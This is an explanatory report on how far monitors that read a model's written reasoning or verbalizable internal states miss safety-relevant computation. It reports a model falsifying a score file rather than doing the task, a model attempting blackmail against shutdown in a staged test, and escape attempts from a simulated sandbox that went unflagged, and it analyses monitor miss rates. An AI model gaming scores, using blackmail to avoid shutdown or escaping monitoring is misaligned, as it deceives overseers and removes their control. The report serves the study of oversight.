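# How much safety-relevant computation escapes monitors that read only what a model can put into words

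## What monitors read, and three meanings of "how much"

AI monitoring means checking on an AI system while it works, so that people can stop it before it does harm or find out afterwards what went wrong. Monitoring matters most for agents, which are language models that run code, browse the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have.

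The monitor is often a second language model that reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes out before or between its answers and actions. A CoT monitor reads that text and flags signs of misbehaviour, and the developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that CoT monitors outperform monitors that see only actions.

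Other monitors look inside the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system whose bottom layer is activation probes, small detectors that run on the model's internal numbers. The layers above are a model-based reviewer, then investigating agents, and finally people. Concept readouts also look inside the model, turning its internal numbers into named concepts or sentences that a person can inspect. One of them, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that a model's internal state disposes it to say.

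CoT monitors and readouts like the J-lens both depend on the relevant computation reaching words, either in the model's written reasoning or in an internal state that is ready to be put into words. By one measure, more than 90% of the activity inside a model is in neither place, but this doesn't mean that these monitors have a 90% chance of missing a dangerous act.

### One forward pass, and what writing adds

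A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 splits "crookedly" into fragments that include "ook" and "edly". Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Before the first layer, this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer in turn reads the vector, computes an update and adds it back in. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, fetches information from earlier positions, and the rest transforms the information already at the current position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed along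 the way are the model's activations.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute. Some reasoning does fit. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing out any working. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that 21, then 42, then 49 became prominent in successively deeper layers during that pass. A much longer calculation would need more layers than the model has.

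The model can get around this by writing. Each token it produces joins the input, where the bottom layer reads it on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that no other route leads from late layers back to early ones. Attention lets later positions look up what earlier positions computed, but only at the same depth or higher. A result that the network needs to process again from the start therefore has to go through text. The chain of thought serves as working memory, much as paper does for someone doing long multiplication, and any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must leave some trace there.

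To make the argument measurable, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without an interpretable intermediate step such as written reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound at 21,235 for one of Google's Gemma 4 models. For DiffusionGemma, a sister model that refines its text over repeated rounds, the bound is 23,571 if people can interpret what passes from one round to the next and 608,016 if they cannot. These are upper bounds that count very small steps, so we can't tell from them how elaborate a plan a model could form without an interpretable step. But the difference between DiffusionGemma's two bounds shows that the answer to "how much" depends heavily on which intermediate steps people can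 read.

The guarantee also applies only to tasks hard enough that a model has to reason in writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. On easier tasks, which may well include harmful acts, a model often writes out its reasoning anyway, but training could remove that habit. Even when writing is necessary, the text can contain a harmless-looking part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations. The range of tasks that need no writing is also growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models reason better without a chain of thought (CoT), and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they scale.

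### From computation to alarm

In Anthropic's pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score. Instead of changing the system, it edited the file that held the score. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-lens showed "realistic" over the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intent to make the fake data look plausible.

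The path begins with a computation that drives the act. Something in the network made editing the file more probable than doing the work.

That computation may or may not take a verbalizable form. A verbalizable representation is an internal state that disposes a model to say a certain word, now or later, even if it never does. Such states were evidently present in the audit. But if training had rewarded the same trick thousands of times, the model might make the edit as routinely as it closes a bracket, with no representation like "manipulation" active. Anthropic's researchers found that some routine processing runs without verbalizable representations, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might do the same.

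Even if the representation exists, a monitor can detect it only if a readout or the written reasoning shows it. The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and readers can't make sense of some of its word lists. An agent in this position could also truthfully write in its chain of thought that it is "updating the values in the results file" without revealing the representation.

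Finally, the monitor has to raise an alarm about what it reads. The word "manipulation" is suspicious in itself, but "realistic" could also turn up when an agent designs honest test data. A monitor that flagged every word like "realistic" would soon overwhelm the people who review its alarms, so its designers set a threshold, and some real cases fall below it.

A monitor can bypass most of this path by comparing the score file before and after the edit, which requires no access to the model's reasoning. This works when the act itself looks wrong, as it does here, but works much less well when the act is ambiguous and only its purpose is harmful.

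### Which computation is safety-relevant

In this report, safety-relevant computation is computation that changes whether a harmful act happens. We can test for it by altering the computation, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and measuring whether the act becomes more or less frequent.

Taken very literally, this would include almost everything. An agent that lost its grasp of file syntax could not falsify a score file, at least not in a form that any program would accept, but it could not make an honest edit either. The useful comparison is between the harmful act and the harmless one the agent might have performed instead. Grammar, bracket-matching and line-counting usually don't count, because both acts need them equally. Recognising which year a document mentions is normally routine too, but it becomes safety-relevant if somebody trains a model to misbehave only when it sees a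 particular year.

The definition also covers computation that restrains an agent. Anthropic's researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario as an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the internal directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", which carried the model's recognition that the scene was artificial. After that, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so the recognition was only one of the things restraining it. The recognition was still safety-relevant by the test above, and a monitor that searched only for words about threats and leverage would have missed it.

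### Activity share, causal share and miss rate

"How much escapes" can refer to three different fractions, and a figure for one often gets quoted as though it settled another.

The activity share is the fraction of a model's internal activity that lies outside verbalizable form. To estimate it, Anthropic's researchers approximated the model's verbalizable representations with the J-space, the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors (typically no more than 25). In the layers they measured, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, meaning how much they vary across texts and positions. The "more than nine-tenths" figure comes from this result. It probably overstates the unreadable part somewhat, since a concept that takes two tokens to name can count as outside the J-space. Variance also measures size, which is a poor guide to importance. The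 features the researchers examined outside the J-space mostly handled low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

The causal share is the fraction of influence on a task that comes from computation that is not in verbalizable form. The same researchers tested this with 90 questions that require an unstated middle step, such as working out that a country is China. They built a vector for each middle step without using the J-lens, split it into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part for its counterpart from a different step. The J-space part typically held only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to fit the new step in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the J-space part fixed, so that the remainder could not act through it, the figure fell to 6%.

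Those percentages come from separate interventions, so they need not add up to 100, and they apply to only one kind of task. When Claude continues a passage of Spanish, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changes nothing, so nearly all of the causal share comes from outside it. A model's causal share varies by task, and a figure for geography questions does not transfer to sabotage.

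The miss rate is the fraction of harmful episodes that a monitor fails to flag. It counts episodes rather than activity, and it is the number that matters to anyone relying on the monitor. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in AISI's tests, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without an alarm, against under 15% for earlier models. The monitor in that test saw only actions, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's computation was verbalizable.

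Miss rates are hard to measure because someone has to know about the episodes the monitor missed. AISI checked one of its cheating monitors against examples that people had found by hand, and it still treats the monitor's count as a lower bound.

A little algebra shows how the quantities connect for a monitor that relies on words. Let *u* be the share of harmful episodes in which the driving computation never takes verbalizable form. Let *s* be the share of the remaining episodes in which a readout or the written reasoning shows it at some point, and *f* the share of those that the monitor flags. Leaving aside lucky alarms, and alarms that the act itself sets off:

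miss rate = 1 − (1 − *u*) × *s* × *f*

The activity share does not enter this calculation. If 95% of a model's activity were outside verbalizable form but handled only grammar and bookkeeping, and every harmful choice went through the other 5%, *u* would be zero. A model with a small activity share could also have a large *u*, because a decision to do harm may involve little of the model's activity. The 28 directions in the blackmail experiment, for example, are a tiny part of what the model represents. With invented values of 0.1 for *u* and 0.9 for both *s* and *f*, the monitor misses 27% of episodes. If *u* is zero, it still misses 19%, because the readout or the monitor sometimes fails even when the words are available.

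A monitor is also more likely to catch the agent in a longer episode, but how much more likely depends on how independent the steps are. Suppose each episode has 200 steps and a telltale word appears at 2% of steps overall. If the steps were independent, the word would appear at least once in about 98% of episodes. They are unlikely to be independent, because whatever keeps the word from appearing at one step probably also keeps it from appearing at the next. In the extreme case, where an episode shows the word at every step or at none, it would appear in only 2% of episodes. A low rate per step is therefore compatible with almost any value of *s*, and only counting whole episodes can determine which value is right.

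The term *u* is the hardest to estimate. It is also a lower bound on the miss rate of any monitor that depends on words alone. Estimating it means showing that information affected what a system did and that the system could not have put that information into words. Psychologists have tried for decades to show this about people. They have long used verbal report as a main sign of conscious access to information, and they have argued over what the absence of a report proves. A person who doesn't report the information may have had no access to it, but they may also have forgotten it, been too unsure to mention it, or been asked about something slightly different.

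## Perception and learning that people cannot report

Surgeons removed the right visual cortex of a patient known as D.B. to take out a benign tumour, and afterwards he said he was blind in the left half of his visual field. In *Looking back*, Weiskrantz (2010) recalls that an eye surgeon, Michael Sanders, noticed D.B. finding an outstretched hand on that side more accurately than Sanders had expected. Weiskrantz, a psychologist who had worked with monkeys, then tested D.B. the way one has to test a monkey, by showing a stimulus in the blind area and requiring a choice between two answers, whether or not D.B. thought he had seen anything.

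D.B.'s eye movements towards an unseen flash matched its position only weakly, but he could point to it quite accurately, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. He also distinguished an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. He did not acknowledge seeing any of these things. Weiskrantz called this blindsight.

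Blindsight is the best-known implicit-explicit dissociation, a case in which information affects a person's behaviour but the person does not report it. The dispute about blindsight is largely over whether the person could report the information, and the same distinction separates two terms of the miss-rate formula. If D.B. could not have reported what guided his choices, his case resembles the episodes counted in *u*, where the computation that drives the behaviour never takes verbalizable form. If he could have reported it but didn't, his case resembles those counted in *s*, and a better question might have elicited the report.

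Much of the later evidence comes from one man, GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes an experiment in which GY used two keys to indicate which way a spot had moved, guessing if necessary, and two others to indicate whether he had any experience of it at all. He reported no awareness of slow-moving spots, but his answers about their direction were still good.

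Critics suspected that blindsight came from stray light reaching the healthy part of the visual field, or from surviving islands of cortex. Stray light is a poor explanation, because patients reliably detected a small light in the damaged field but could not detect it when it fell on the eye's natural blind spot within that field. Islands of cortex may account for some patients, but a brain scan of GY showed no activity in primary visual cortex while he watched moving stimuli. Only a minority of patients with this kind of damage show blindsight.

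### Blind, or reluctant to say "yes"?

A more durable objection is that a person's report depends on how readily they say "yes", as well as on how well they can tell two situations apart. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Suppose that on every trial the visual system produces some amount of evidence for a light, and that noise makes this amount vary even when there is no light. The theory treats the amounts with and without a light as two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their averages, in units of their shared standard deviation, is *d′*, the measure of sensitivity. The person says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Somebody with a very high criterion mostly says "no" even when their sensitivity is good. Psychologists call a tendency toward either answer response bias.

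An observer with a *d′* of 2 and a criterion three standard deviations above the no-light average says "yes" to only 16% of lights and almost never to a blank. If a light appears in one of two intervals and the same observer must say which one, they can pick the interval with more evidence. This choice does not depend on the criterion, and it is right 92% of the time. A single signal is therefore enough to produce someone who denies seeing most lights but can usually tell which interval contained one.

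The philosopher Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that this is what blindsight is. He thinks the patients have conscious vision that is severely degraded and different in quality from normal sight, and that they don't acknowledge it because their criterion is so conservative. GY's measured bias was about as strong as the one in the example when he answered "yes" or "no", and close to zero when he chose between intervals. Phillips needs the vision to differ in quality as well as be weaker, because a fainter version of normal sight would not explain D.B.'s results. In tests by Trevethan and colleagues, D.B. was right on 84% of the stimuli in his blind field and only 50% in his sighted one, according to Scientific American's *Blindsight*.

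GY's reports also changed with the wording of the instructions. He almost never pressed a key for lights in his blind field when told to press on *seeing* something, but he pressed across large parts of the field when told to press on being *aware* of something. In another experiment, he knew where the targets would flash, and at two locations he got 98% and 97% of trials right while reporting awareness on 65% and 62%. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) reports a correlation between GY's ability to discriminate stimuli and his awareness of them, which Phillips would predict if one conscious signal produces both.

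In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that GY was aware of some stimuli, particularly fast ones with high contrast. Their argument relies on faint stimuli that stood still or moved slowly. Their strongest evidence comes from Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli on GY's sighted side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so general caution doesn't explain the gap. But his bets on that side distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

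Phillips replies that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind person can read a traffic light by position and be right as often as anyone else. If blind-field vision looks strange enough, GY might reasonably apply a stricter criterion to it. Michel and Lau answer that GY could not work out which way a line was tilted from a vague sense that something was there. To explain his choices, the experience would have to include the feature he was judging.

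Azzopardi and Cowey tested more directly whether one signal is enough by measuring GY's sensitivity in both kinds of task. In the simplest version of the theory, *d′* in a two-interval choice should be √2 times *d′* in a yes-or-no task. This held for moving stimuli, but for static ones GY's forced choices were better than his yes-or-no answers predicted. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, also found higher forced-choice sensitivity in two macaques with damaged visual cortex. Phillips attributes GY's gap to a criterion that varied from trial to trial, since that lowers measured sensitivity only in the yes-or-no task, where a criterion is used. He also points out that the √2 rule sometimes fails for ordinary observers. Michel and Lau ask why GY's criterion would vary for static stimuli and not for moving ones. They suggest that he had no experience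 of the static ones to keep it steady.

The result of 43% against 3% is the hardest for Phillips to explain, because he has to add a claim about strangeness that nobody has measured independently. Still, it comes from one patient, and it is a difference in reports. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, a 2025 paper, describes eight patients with blindness from brain damage. All eight reported some vision or sensation in the blind field, four of them on more than 10% of trials and four on fewer, which suggests that total absence of experience is less typical than the textbook account implies. Neither side disputes that GY's reports leave out information he can use when he has to choose.

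### Setting awareness against habit

Most of these experiments ask people what they experienced. Larry Jacoby's 1991 process dissociation procedure tries to avoid this by putting conscious knowledge and automatic influence in conflict. People are told either to give the answer that the stimulus suggests (inclusion) or to avoid it (exclusion). Someone who knows what the stimulus was can follow either instruction, whereas an automatic influence pushes towards the same answer both times.

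Let *C* be the probability that conscious knowledge controls the response, and *A* the probability that automatic influence produces the suggested answer when it doesn't. The chances of giving that answer are then:

inclusion = *C* + *A*(1 − *C*)

exclusion = *A*(1 − *C*)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *C*. Dividing the exclusion figure by (1 − *C*) gives *A*.

Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, gave GY an exclusion task. A striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of his visual field, and he had to report the opposite location. He could do this on his sighted side, but on his blind side he tended to name the real location, and did so more often as the contrast rose. At high contrast he chose the real location on 62% of exclusion trials and 64% of inclusion trials. From those figures, Jacoby's equations give *C* = 0.02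 and *A* = 0.62 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.63, where guessing would give an *A* of 0.5. On this reading, the pattern's influence on GY's answers was almost entirely automatic.

Phillips shows that a single conscious signal could produce the same figures. Suppose GY always picks the location with more evidence, and under exclusion reverses his choice only when the evidence is strong enough for him to count it as seeing. If that happens on just 2% of trials, and he is right on those, he names the real location 64% of the time under inclusion and 62% under exclusion. The equations can't separate this from unconscious vision, because they count any knowledge that a person declines to act on as automatic. They also assume that *C* and *A* are independent, so that a stimulus that is easier to see consciously is no more likely to have an automatic effect. Phillips also points out that GY's responses were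 slow, voluntary choices. If unconscious information could guide those, as the orthodox view holds, it is unclear why he couldn't also use it to choose the opposite location.

### Numbers too brief to see

Healthy people also process stimuli they cannot report. In masked priming, an experimenter flashes a stimulus, called the prime, between meaningless patterns that hide it, and then shows a visible target. In *Imaging unconscious semantic priming*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (1998) flashed numbers as primes for 43 milliseconds. Participants pressed a key to say whether the target was larger or smaller than 5. They were about 24 milliseconds faster when the prime was on the same side of 5 as the target. Measures of covert motor activity showed that they were also applying the instructions to the prime and beginning to prepare the response that would have been correct for it.

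The speed difference is an indirect test, which looks for the effect of information on another task. A direct test asks for the information itself, here by having participants detect or identify the prime. Researchers disagree about how badly people have to do on the direct test before a prime counts as unconscious. Under a subjective threshold, they only have to say they saw nothing or were guessing, so a prime can count as unconscious when someone saw it faintly but was reluctant to say so. Under an objective threshold, their forced choices must be no better than chance, so *d′* must be zero. That removes response bias, but it counts any above-chance guessing as awareness, which rules out blindsight by definition.

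In an influential 1986 review, Daniel Holender examined experiments on masked words, words at the edge of vision and speech played to an ear that people were ignoring. He judged that they provided little or no evidence of unconscious perception. According to Greenwald and Draine (1994), in *Unnoticed subliminal influence*, he argued that the direct tests were not sensitive enough to pick up the conscious effects of barely visible stimuli. *Unconscious processes* points out that other reviewers called the same findings conclusive and overwhelming evidence for perception without awareness. The reviewers disagreed about what a direct test has to achieve, and Holender took the stricter view.

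Later experiments answered some of this. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) had participants respond within a narrow time window and found reliable priming by the meaning of masked words. The effect appeared only if the target followed the prime within about 100 milliseconds. A pair with a visible prime also influenced the following trial, but a pair with a masked prime had no detectable influence on it. These differences are harder to attribute to faint conscious perception than a difference in the size of the priming effect would be.

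The primes might also have triggered habits. If the same few numbers keep appearing as visible targets, participants may come to associate each with a key press, which a hidden "8" could then trigger. In *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*, Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues found priming from two-digit numbers that had never appeared as targets, which a learned key press can't explain. But Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found that masked numbers primed responses only when participants were attending at the moment the numbers appeared.

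Researchers still disagree about how to analyse such data. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) describes a new experiment on priming by word meaning, with primes of varying duration. Whether the priming counts as unconscious depends critically on the choice of analysis.

### Learning rules that one cannot state

In 1967 Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that followed a small set of hidden rules. He then told them that the rules existed and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. They got about 79% right, although they could say very little about the rules. Reber called this implicit learning.

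They may have learned which pairs of letters often appear in such strings and which never do, rather than the rules. Perruchet and Pacteau reported in 1990 that people who had studied only the pairs could also sort whole strings better than chance. Someone who relies on familiar pairs may honestly tell an experimenter that they don't know any rules.

In Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer's 1987 experiments on how people learn movements, participants pressed the key beneath whichever of four lights came on. Those whose lights followed a repeating sequence of ten positions became much faster than those who saw a random order. Most of the healthy participants noticed the repetition, so their improvement is weak evidence of unconscious learning. But patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, got faster too, even though they did not notice the repetition.

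David Shanks and Mark St. John reviewed this literature in 1994 and proposed two criteria for showing that learning is unconscious. The information criterion requires the awareness test to cover the information that actually changed performance. Questions about rules fail this criterion if people were using letter pairs. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Asking people whether they noticed a pattern in the lights probably fails this criterion, because someone with a vague sense of what comes next may say "no" but still predict the next light correctly when pressed for an answer. Shanks and St. John concluded that research had not yet established unconscious learning in people.

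The second condition creates a problem. Researchers can make a direct test more sensitive by letting people recognise or guess instead of describe, but unconscious knowledge may then help them too. For example, a letter string can feel familiar without the person knowing why. A sensitive enough awareness test may therefore eliminate the dissociation even if the original knowledge was unconscious.

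### When "no awareness" means a weak test

Contextual cuing, a newer learning task, shows how much can depend on the sensitivity criterion. Participants search for a letter T among L shapes and find it faster in repeated displays. At the end, they try to tell the repeated displays from new ones. If they do no better than chance, researchers usually describe the learning as unconscious.

*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) collected 181 of these awareness analyses from 73 studies. In 78.5% of them, the difference from chance was not statistically significant. If participants knew nothing, that figure should have been about 95%, so it is not good evidence of unawareness. Among the analyses with enough data to pool, the average awareness score was 0.31 standard deviations above chance. It was still 0.16 above chance after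 the researchers excluded every result that was significant on its own.

An experiment needs roughly 80 participants to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. Most of these experiments were far too small for that. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) puts the average power of the awareness tests at about 0.2, so they would miss real awareness about four times in five. Longer tests also help. In one experiment, Smyth and Shanks found that scores were no different from chance over 24 trials but clearly above chance over 96.

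Vadillo and colleagues' conclusion that the participants' learning was conscious goes a little beyond the data. A group can score above chance because some people recognise a few of the displays, and that recognition may not have made their searches any faster. But the pooled figures do undermine the claim that the participants knew nothing, on which the original argument for unconscious learning depended.

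Some researchers look instead for a correlation between awareness and learning, and take its absence as a sign that the learning was unconscious. Shanks gives the example of an experiment with a nonsignificant correlation of 0.14. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.62, so the data could not rule out a strong relationship. Noisy measures make this worse by hiding correlations that exist. *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes* makes this point about contextual cuing.

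### Selecting the "unaware" afterwards

When participants turn out to be somewhat aware, a researcher may analyze only those who scored at chance on the awareness test. Shanks argues that, because of regression to the mean, learning or priming in this subgroup doesn't show that the effect was unconscious.

Suppose a group averages 60% on an awareness test where chance is 50%. Suppose also that the test has a reliability of 0.3, meaning that real differences between people account for 30% of the variation in scores and noise for the rest. The best estimate of somebody's true score then lies between their own result and the group's average, and the reliability determines how much weight each gets. For people who scored 50%, the estimate is:

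0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 60 = 57%

So the "unaware" participants are, on average, aware. They scored lower than the others mostly because of bad luck, and on a second test they would be expected to score about 57%. With a reliability of 0.9, the expected score would be 51%, and the selection would bias the results much less.

Shanks shows the consequence for the performance measure by simulating 200 participants. Each participant has a single amount of knowledge that determines both a priming score and an awareness score, with separate random errors. The model contains no unconscious process. The average priming score is 101 for the whole group and still 64 for participants with awareness scores of zero or less.

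Shanks applies the argument to a much-cited study by Clark and Squire, in which participants learned to blink at a sound that came before a puff of air to the eye. Participants counted as unaware if they correctly answered no more than 12 of 17 questions about the timing. The unaware participants learned when the sound and the puff overlapped, but not when there was a gap between them. With the overlap, awareness and learning scores were almost uncorrelated, so a group with low awareness scores would be expected to learn about as much as everyone else. With the gap, the correlation was about 0.7, so a low awareness score predicted poor learning. Shanks concedes that regression doesn't explain why the two correlations were so different, though he thinks Clark and Squire's account doesn't either.

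Shanks's argument undermines the inference that participants were unaware, but it doesn't prove that they were aware. He simulates a mixed population in which half the participants really are unaware, and there the selection method gives the right answer. But the result looks the same whether or not the selected participants really are unaware. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin challenged his conclusion in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them.

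Other researchers have tried to repair the method. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, examine a procedure based on Bayes factors, which compare how well a person's answers fit "no knowledge" with how well they fit "some knowledge". The procedure counts a participant as unaware only if the answers support "no knowledge", so an inconclusive score no longer qualifies. This may leave many people unclassified, especially after a short test.

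### Dissociations that hold up better

Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer would give up selection entirely. They argue that even when people rate a stimulus as unseen on some trials, they can be good at discriminating it. They recommend looking for functional dissociations between direct and indirect tests, an approach that doesn't require anyone to be completely unaware. The experimenter changes some condition and checks whether results on the two tests change differently.

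In 2003, Vorberg and colleagues measured how a masked arrow affected the speed of responses to a visible arrow that followed it. The effect grew as they lengthened the interval between the two arrows, whether the masked arrow was becoming easier to see, becoming harder to see or staying invisible throughout. If the effect on speed and the arrow's visibility both depended on the strength of one signal, that signal would have had to get stronger and weaker at the same time when the arrow became harder to see. The two tests might still draw on different features of the arrow, but then people's caution about reporting what they saw would not be enough to explain the result.

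The evidence for priming therefore looks secure, though the effect is only tens of milliseconds and usually fades within a fraction of a second. Learning in patients with amnesia lasts longer, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on selecting healthy people with low awareness scores. Weiskrantz recalls that his earlier work on amnesic patients, who stored information without remembering it, made blindsight easier for him to accept. Blindsight produces the largest effects, with forced-choice accuracy sometimes above 90%, but in very few people, and its interpretation is still disputed. The evidence is weakest for the idea that healthy people learn elaborate rules without any reportable knowledge of them.

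None of these sizes can serve as an estimate of *u*, because psychologists designed the tasks to make dissociations likely. The results show that unreported information can affect a choice, but not how often it does so in ordinary life.

### Why only some processing is reportable

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, offers an explanation of the divide. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of its main proponents, restate it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on Anthropic's claim that a language model has something similar. They start from the premise that most processing is non-conscious. Specialised circuits, many running at once, automatically recognise faces, parse sentences and keep the body balanced. These circuits are fast but have little access to one another's results.

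According to the theory, the brain also has a network with long-range connections that selects one piece of information at a time and makes it available to all the specialised circuits. These include the circuits that produce speech, so people can report whatever enters the workspace. They can also remember it, reason with it and apply it to a new task. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is just this general availability. Many people reject that philosophical claim, but the account of reportability doesn't depend on it.

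The evidence includes a response called ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that people consciously see, activity suddenly increases, spreads through much of the cortex and sustains itself. A masked stimulus produces a local wave that dies out quickly, which fits how briefly masked priming lasts. When a stimulus is right at the threshold of visibility, the same image sometimes sets off the full response and sometimes doesn't, with little in between. This all-or-nothing pattern is hard to reconcile with Phillips's view that unreported information is also conscious and merely falls below a criterion. The workspace also has a very limited capacity. People concentrating on one thing can overlook a person in a gorilla suit, or take hundreds of milliseconds longer to perceive something else.

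Blindsight is harder for the theory to explain. GY's choices were deliberate, yet on the standard interpretation the information behind them never entered his workspace. Perhaps the instructions did enter it and prepared a route from the visual circuits to the response. The masked-number experiments make this plausible, since participants applied a conscious instruction to numbers they could not see. Such a route would work only for the task it was set up for, and could fail when GY had to give the opposite answer.

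The theory also predicts that a single prepared step can run without the workspace, but that a calculation that passes the result of one step to another cannot. Sackur and Dehaene tested this in 2009 with digits flashed too briefly to see. People did better than chance at adding two to an unseen digit, or at comparing it with five, but they could not add two and then compare the result with five.

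## Implicit attitudes and people's accounts of their own behaviour

A masked digit affects a person's behaviour for a fraction of a second, but social psychologists have argued that many people hold lasting evaluations of racial and other groups that they cannot detect by introspection. They also argue that these evaluations influence how people treat others. Much of the evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998.

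### From key presses to a score

In the race version of the test, Black and White faces and good and bad words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In one part, White faces share a key with good words, and Black faces share the other with bad words. In another part, the pairings switch. Someone who associates White people with good things more readily than Black people should be faster with the first arrangement.

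The score, *D*, is the difference between a participant's average response times in the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of their response times across the test. A participant who averages 700 milliseconds in one arrangement and 850 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300, gets a *D* of 0.5. The IAT is an indirect test, and a questionnaire about racial attitudes is the corresponding direct test.

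People's implicit attitudes often differ from the ones they report. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) analysed results from 3.3 million Americans who took the Implicit Association Test online between 2007 and 2020. On the test, 65% associated good more readily with White people than with Black people, but only 29% said they preferred White people, and 60% said they liked both groups equally. Among Black Americans, 33% showed an implicit preference for their own group, while 56% said they preferred it. Across all participants, the correlation between the two measures was 0.30.

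This gap seemed to explain why large inequalities remained in jobs, housing and health care even though, by the 1980s, White Americans expressed much less racial hostility in surveys than they once had. Morehouse and Banaji write that a questionnaire could miss prejudice because people hide it from the researcher, protect their self-image, or have no access to it. Psychologists in this field gave most weight to lack of access, so they interpreted the gap as bias that people don't know they have.

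The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Whether someone counts as having a preference depends on how large a *D* score researchers require and which answers the questionnaire offers, so part of the difference between 65% and 29% may come from where each scale sets its neutral range. The low correlation doesn't depend on that range, but it has a different limitation.

### Noise that looks like dissociation

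Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. How much it does so depends on the reliability of each measure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose people's implicit and explicit attitudes really correlate at 0.5, and that the reaction-time test has a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8. Researchers should then expect to see:

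0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32

That is close to the 0.30 in the online data. Even if both tests measured exactly the same attitude, noise would limit their correlation to 0.63, so a correlation below 1 does not by itself show that they measure different attitudes.

Estimates of the IAT's reliability vary a lot. *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), from Replication Index, a blog persistently critical of the test, collects retest correlations of about 0.4 for sittings a few hours apart and 0.22 to 0.30 for sittings a few days apart. Scores are more consistent within a single sitting. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) found this consistency reported in only a fifth of the studies it reviewed, but the distribution fitted to those figures averages about 0.7. Anything that stays constant during one sitting, including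 mood and skill at switching between rules, contributes to that figure.

With an observed correlation of 0.30 and a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, solving the formula for the true correlation gives 0.40 if the IAT's reliability is 0.7, 0.53 if it is 0.4, and 0.67 if it is 0.25. Morehouse and Banaji cite a statistical model that estimates the true correlation at 0.47. So noise probably explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

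Some of the instability could be real change rather than noise. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, respond to a critic who made this argument in defence of implicit measures. But an association that comes and goes within days is unlikely to be a lasting hidden attitude. Replication Index also cites multi-year studies in which the reliable part of IAT scores stayed highly stable, which looks more like a steady trait measured with a lot of noise.

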